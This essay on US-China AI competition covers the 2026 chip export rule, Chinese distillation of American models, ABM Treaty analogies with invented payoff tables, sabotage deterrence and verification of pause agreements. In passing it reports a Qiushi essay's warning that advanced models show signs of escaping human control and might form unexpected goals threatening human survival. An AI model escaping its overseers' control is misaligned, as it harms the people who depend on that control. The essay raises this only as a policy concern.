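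The law firm Morrison Foerster explains the terms in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An exporter needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The News International puts that at roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at 16,000 units each. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, so a company cannot avoid the limit by splitting its computing among them. Data centers already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers.

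The rule's effects appeared within days. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models, dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes people familiar with the company who expect the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had planned a November release for a model with about three trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), but the rule could delay it until early 2027 or later.

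These reports rely on anonymous sources, and forecasts made in the first week of a new rule may be wrong. Z.AI also found a partial way around its shortage. It released a model a quarter of the size, built on an existing one, and said a new design let it match models with two to three trillion parameters. If that is right, scarce chips have slowed Chinese developers but also pushed them to use computing more efficiently.

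In the hedge model, American chip controls lower China's chance of winning and raise its cost of competing, both of which make a treaty more attractive to Beijing. Safeguard put similar pressure on Moscow by threatening to make Soviet missiles less effective, whereas the chip controls hold back the Chinese program itself.

### Catching up by copying

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. This saves the developer much of the cost of working out how to produce such answers itself.

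Chinese developers seem to have distilled American models on a large scale. In September 2026, Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, said it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. The same month, US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of systematically exploiting American models, according to Hindustan Times' *Is China Stealing American AI?* (2026). RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site summarizing a report in The Information, reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for models they released in October. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated distillation methods, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026).

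People still dispute how much of China's AI progress comes from distillation. American officials accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model this way, but researchers interviewed for *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) said the evidence was lacking, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations. American officials and companies have reason to attribute Chinese success to copying, and Chinese companies have reason to deny it.

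The DeepSeek researchers' internal estimate is more useful because they had no public audience to persuade. They thought they were three to six months behind and would be nine months behind if they lost all access to distillation. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives nine months as the upper limit. By that estimate, distillation shortens DeepSeek's lag by about three to six months, and a Chinese developer without it would still be less than a year behind.

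Soviet engineers could read about Safeguard in American magazines, but they could not build a better radar by studying the signals from an American one. A country that is behind in AI but can copy the leader loses less when the leader gets ahead, so it has less reason to give up its own chance of winning to stop the race.

Copying works only while the follower can use the leader's model, though. American companies are getting better at detecting distillation, and they could keep their strongest systems private. A laboratory that used a secret model to speed up its own research would give its rivals nothing to copy, and that is the situation they should fear most. Distillation therefore protects China much better against losing a commercial race than against a sudden American breakthrough.

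Open-weight models help countries that are much further behind. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough chips can download and run them. According to Epoch AI, the best of these models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A country with no frontier developer can use nearly current AI without training any. Such a country may have more to lose from a treaty that stopped these releases than from a race it isn't part of. China also has a business reason to keep supplying them. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that China's open AI strategy reinforces its industrial dominance.

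### What Chinese texts say about limits

The most authoritative recent Chinese statement is an essay by Qing Yuan (2026) in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Qing Yuan warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI improvement, AI systems might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan adds that no country can control these risks alone because they cross borders.

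Cost and Chinese inferiority play almost no part in Qing Yuan's argument. Qing Yuan cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries have 87 percent of large models and 91 percent of the industry's venture investment, but does so on behalf of developing countries that lack computing power and data. Qing Yuan also complains that repeated rounds of "unilateral" export controls by "individual countries", plainly meaning the United States, split the global supply chain and damage trust, but does not concede that the controls are working.

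The proposals are also cautious. Qing Yuan wants safety "red lines" that nobody may cross and AI that always stays under human control, but also wants industry to have room to experiment and each country to choose how to regulate. The essay suggests that cooperation begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. It does not propose a cap on computing power, a limit on training or a pause.

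Other Chinese sources come closer to asking for limits. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), a commentary in a state newspaper, argues that slowing down and building a foundation for safety is better than seeking quick success. It says countries with advanced AI have a greater responsibility to prevent reckless development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. That responsibility would fall most heavily on the United States, although China could also count as advanced. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers warned about in September.

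In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 percent, the lowest on record. A government trying to persuade its people to accept limits because the country was losing would be unlikely to emphasize a narrow gap. But public texts are poor evidence of private fear. Soviet diplomats at SALT talked about peace and equality and never said their side expected to lose, and Beijing has a similar reason to hide any pessimism.

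The four claims therefore fit China unevenly. China is behind in models and probably further behind in computing power. Its engineers know this, and its leaders presumably do too. American controls have made competition more expensive, but there is no public evidence that Chinese leaders consider it unaffordable. The claim about the decision does not yet apply to China, because Beijing has not proposed a limit comparable to the one Moscow proposed in December 1970.

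### The hedge with AI's numbers

For AI, the formula behind the hedge also needs a term for civilian benefits, because the models that governments might limit also write software and help with medicine and science. Interceptors have no civilian use, so the ABM Treaty gave up no such benefits. A limit on advanced AI would give up some, and the formula should add their value to the value of racing.

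These numbers are also invented. The follower has a one-in-ten chance of winning, which would be worth 100, and its rival has a four-in-ten chance. If the follower can copy its rival, it loses 20 instead of 100 when the rival wins, and competing uses up 5 instead of 20.

| Follower's situation | Win | Rival's success | Cost | Civilian value | Value of racing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
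| Cannot copy, no civilian value (Moscow in 1972) | +10 | −40 | −20 | 0 | −50 | Sign |
| Can copy, no civilian value | +10 | −8 | −5 | 0 | −3 | Barely sign |
| Can copy, civilian value of 20 | +10 | −8 | −5 | +20 | +17 | Refuse |
| Controls end copying, civilian value of 20 | +10 | −40 | −20 | +20 | −30 | Sign |

Successful American controls could therefore make the weaker side want a treaty, as Safeguard may have done. They could also widen the stronger side's lead and make it less willing to sign one. Washington could use the controls as a bargaining chip, since it can loosen them much more easily than the Army could have torn down finished missile sites. But the official announcement describes the November rule as a way to protect American leadership and does not mention trading it for anything.

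### No equivalent of extra warheads

The Soviet Union could always answer an American defense by adding missiles. Nobody has shown that a country can offset a rival's AI lead as cheaply and predictably.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, proposes sabotage as a substitute. Any country that made a bid for AI dominance would expect its rivals to disable the project, first with cyberattacks and then, if necessary, with strikes on data centers. That threat would deter the bid, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters an attack. The paper's name for this is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

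The analogy between nuclear deterrence and threats to sabotage AI projects has weak points. A missile can deter without being launched, and both sides can count missiles. A saboteur has to find the right project, get past defenses that outsiders can't inspect, and succeed again if the target rebuilds. A country also has to judge when a rival's research has become a bid for dominance. The two sides could judge this differently, and a strike based on a mistake might start a war.

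The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* makes a deeper objection to nuclear-style deterrence in a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. If the first country to succeed gains an overwhelming and lasting advantage, both countries have a reason to launch an unsafe system before the other does. This argument is weaker if the second country catches up in a few months, as Chinese developers usually have, because arriving first is then worth much less.

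China also already has a large nuclear force. An American AI lead would threaten China's survival only if it undermined that force, for example by helping the United States find China's missile submarines or stop its missiles. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects specialists' papers on whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance. China could accept being second unless AGI would change the balance that much, in which case its position would resemble that of the Soviet Union facing accurate MIRVs and a thin American defense.

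Some researchers propose guarantees aimed at this fear. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes between a guarantee that AI will leave the balance of power among major states roughly unchanged and a narrower promise not to undermine another country's sovereignty or nuclear deterrent. The narrower promise is closer to the ABM Treaty, which also let the stronger side get ahead in other areas as long as the weaker side could still retaliate.

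### What a treaty could check

The ABM Treaty depended on large radars that took years to build and were visible to satellites. AI has no component that is both as slow to build and as specific to the forbidden activity. Satellite images can show a large data center, but not whether its chips are being used to train a new model or answer customers' questions.

Smaller amounts of computing are easier to hide. At eight chips to a server, the 750 H100s in the American rule would fill about 94 servers, which would fit in one room. Training a frontier model takes far more chips, so inspectors would have a better chance of noticing the training. But any limit low enough to stop all useful progress would have to cover equipment much harder to find than a radar.

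The hardware guarantees would rely on security devices inside the chips that let a country prove how it was using them. That might reveal less about the owner's work than letting foreign inspectors into its laboratories. But both countries would have to trust the devices, and the United States designs most of the best chips. A Chinese government that already accuses Washington of using technology as a weapon would have reason to distrust the devices.

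The speed of AI progress also makes cheating more dangerous. Six months' notice of withdrawal seemed enough in 1972 because nobody could build a national missile defense in that time. In AI, six months is close to the average gap between the two countries. The SALT negotiations lasted thirty months, more than four times that gap. Qing Yuan similarly complains that international negotiations on AI take years while the technology keeps changing.

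*Agreements Have a Clock* analyzes this as a game between two countries. A pause lowers the risk of catastrophe and saves development costs, which could pay for verification, but each country still gains by advancing in secret. Between equals, the agreement holds only if a cheater would need a long lead to gain a decisive advantage. If that critical window is two years, the other country has time to discover the cheating and resume its own work, but if it is two months, even good inspectors might be too late.

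### Should a lagging power wait until it has caught up?

A country that is behind has a strong argument against any limit that freezes both sides where they are, because the leader would keep its better models while the follower promised not to build its own. Moscow rejected a ban on testing MIRVs (missiles with several warheads each) for this reason and accepted limits only after it had its own. On this view, China should keep building until it reaches equality and negotiate then, as Moscow did with its ICBMs.

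Chinese texts suggest that Beijing would take this argument seriously. Qing Yuan warns against creating a "new historical injustice" in AI and wants to preserve countries' freedom to develop. Some Western analysts share the concern. Krasodomski's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) argues that governments should take Anthropic's warning seriously but not use it as cover for entrenching American laboratories.

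It depends on the kind of limit. A freeze would keep the country behind, while a ceiling would let it catch up. The ABM Treaty was a ceiling, since it allowed each side 100 interceptors at a site whether or not it had built them. *Agreements Have a Clock* describes Plan A, an AI ceiling proposed by the AI Futures Project. The United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI matched top human experts, and resume in 2040.

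Under such a plan, a follower seven months behind in 2035 could catch up and then have 53 months of equality before the restart. A follower 14 months behind would have 46. The study makes the general point that pauses late in a period of rapid progress let the follower catch up with the leader at a high level of capability. Catching up this way is much better for China than trying to win from behind, if it can trust the pause.

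Waiting to catch up before accepting limits is also riskier in AI than it was for the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders could expect to catch up in MIRVs because the number of warheads a missile needed did not rise every few months. In AI the leader keeps improving, and its lead might grow if AI began to do most AI research. A follower that refused every limit until it reached equality might never reach it, or might find that the leader no longer needed an agreement. The follower's best time to negotiate would therefore be while the gap was still small.

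The strength of that reply depends on whether Chinese developers expect their lag to grow. They have some reason to think it will not, because the gap has sometimes shrunk to four months since 2023. But the November rule and the blocking of distillation give them a reason to reconsider.

### What could make the leader sign

The US Senate helped bring about the ABM Treaty by making an American missile defense hard to fund, which left Pentagon officials eager to limit the Soviet one. Congress has much less power to restrict funding for AI because private investors pay for most of the American effort. Senators could regulate the companies, but they could not end the race by refusing to appropriate money. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, writes that the only constraints on the two AI races, among companies and between the superpowers, are "financial and physical".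 Investors who lost confidence might come closer than Congress to doing what the Senate did in 1969, but they could withdraw without a vote and return just as quickly.

The Pentagon's reasoning in 1969 could also apply to AI. Laird and Packard wanted an agreement to bind the Soviet Union because they expected Congress to hold the United States back. An American government that wanted to slow AI for safety would face a similar problem with China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. This small gap gives China bargaining power. If China were five years behind, the United States could pause without needing its agreement.

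A leader has the most reason to sign when its lead is small, while a follower has the most reason when that lead is large, so it is hard to find a time when both want a treaty. In 1972 domestic politics helped to overcome this problem by making it difficult for the United States to use its large technical lead.

A danger that threatens both sides could also lead both to accept limits. Nobody in 1972 feared that interceptors would escape their owners' control. Suppose both countries could gain a civilian value of 20 from AI, and the leader has a 40% chance of winning while its rival has a 10% chance. By the same formula, racing is worth 40 − 10 − 20 + 20 = 30 to the leader, against 17 to a follower that can copy. If both believed that a race carried an expected loss of 20 from catastrophe, the follower would sign and the leader would refuse. If they put the expected loss above 30, both would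 sign. The leader must expect a larger loss than the follower before it will sign, because it gives up more by not racing.

People at the leading American companies have started to make that case. Chinese policymakers noticed warnings from Anthropic's researchers, including one about the possibility of human extinction. Bell Laboratories gave the government a similarly unwelcome assessment of Safeguard in 1970. The comparison is limited because Bell wanted to leave the missile-defense business, while Anthropic is still building AI.

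Opponents of limits on AI start from the power that AI could give a state. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that the United States and China are investing so heavily because of this power. Laird and Packard held the same position on missile defense in early 1969, before they came to doubt that Congress would pay for it.

A country that is behind could also get limits by threatening the leader. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a scenario in which an American company develops a system that can do almost all remote work, and China threatens war to stop the United States from using it to race further ahead. To avoid a possible nuclear war, the two governments agree that China may verify that American development is moving slowly. Most of the monitoring applies to the United States,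 because China has few chips to monitor, and China might receive older models or a share of the economic benefits. Moscow never obtained anything so one-sided. It insisted on equal limits and accepted a freeze on new ICBM launchers in exchange. A treaty that put inspectors mainly in American data centers would also struggle to win the two-thirds vote that the Senate requires.

The leader could also try to reassure its rival without accepting limits on development. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States might credibly promise not to trample its adversaries if AI gave it a decisive advantage. Such a promise would be very hard to make credible if they were confident that the United States would gain that advantage and use it. It would be more feasible if they were unsure, and could be enough to keep them from starting a preventive war. Safeguard's critics did not ask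 Moscow to rely on American intentions. The ABM Treaty restricted what each side could build, and Soviet satellites could check American compliance.

In June 2026 Ferguson saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China. China had the more obvious reason to want one, but its published position had not gone beyond general red lines, and the United States was still tightening its controls.
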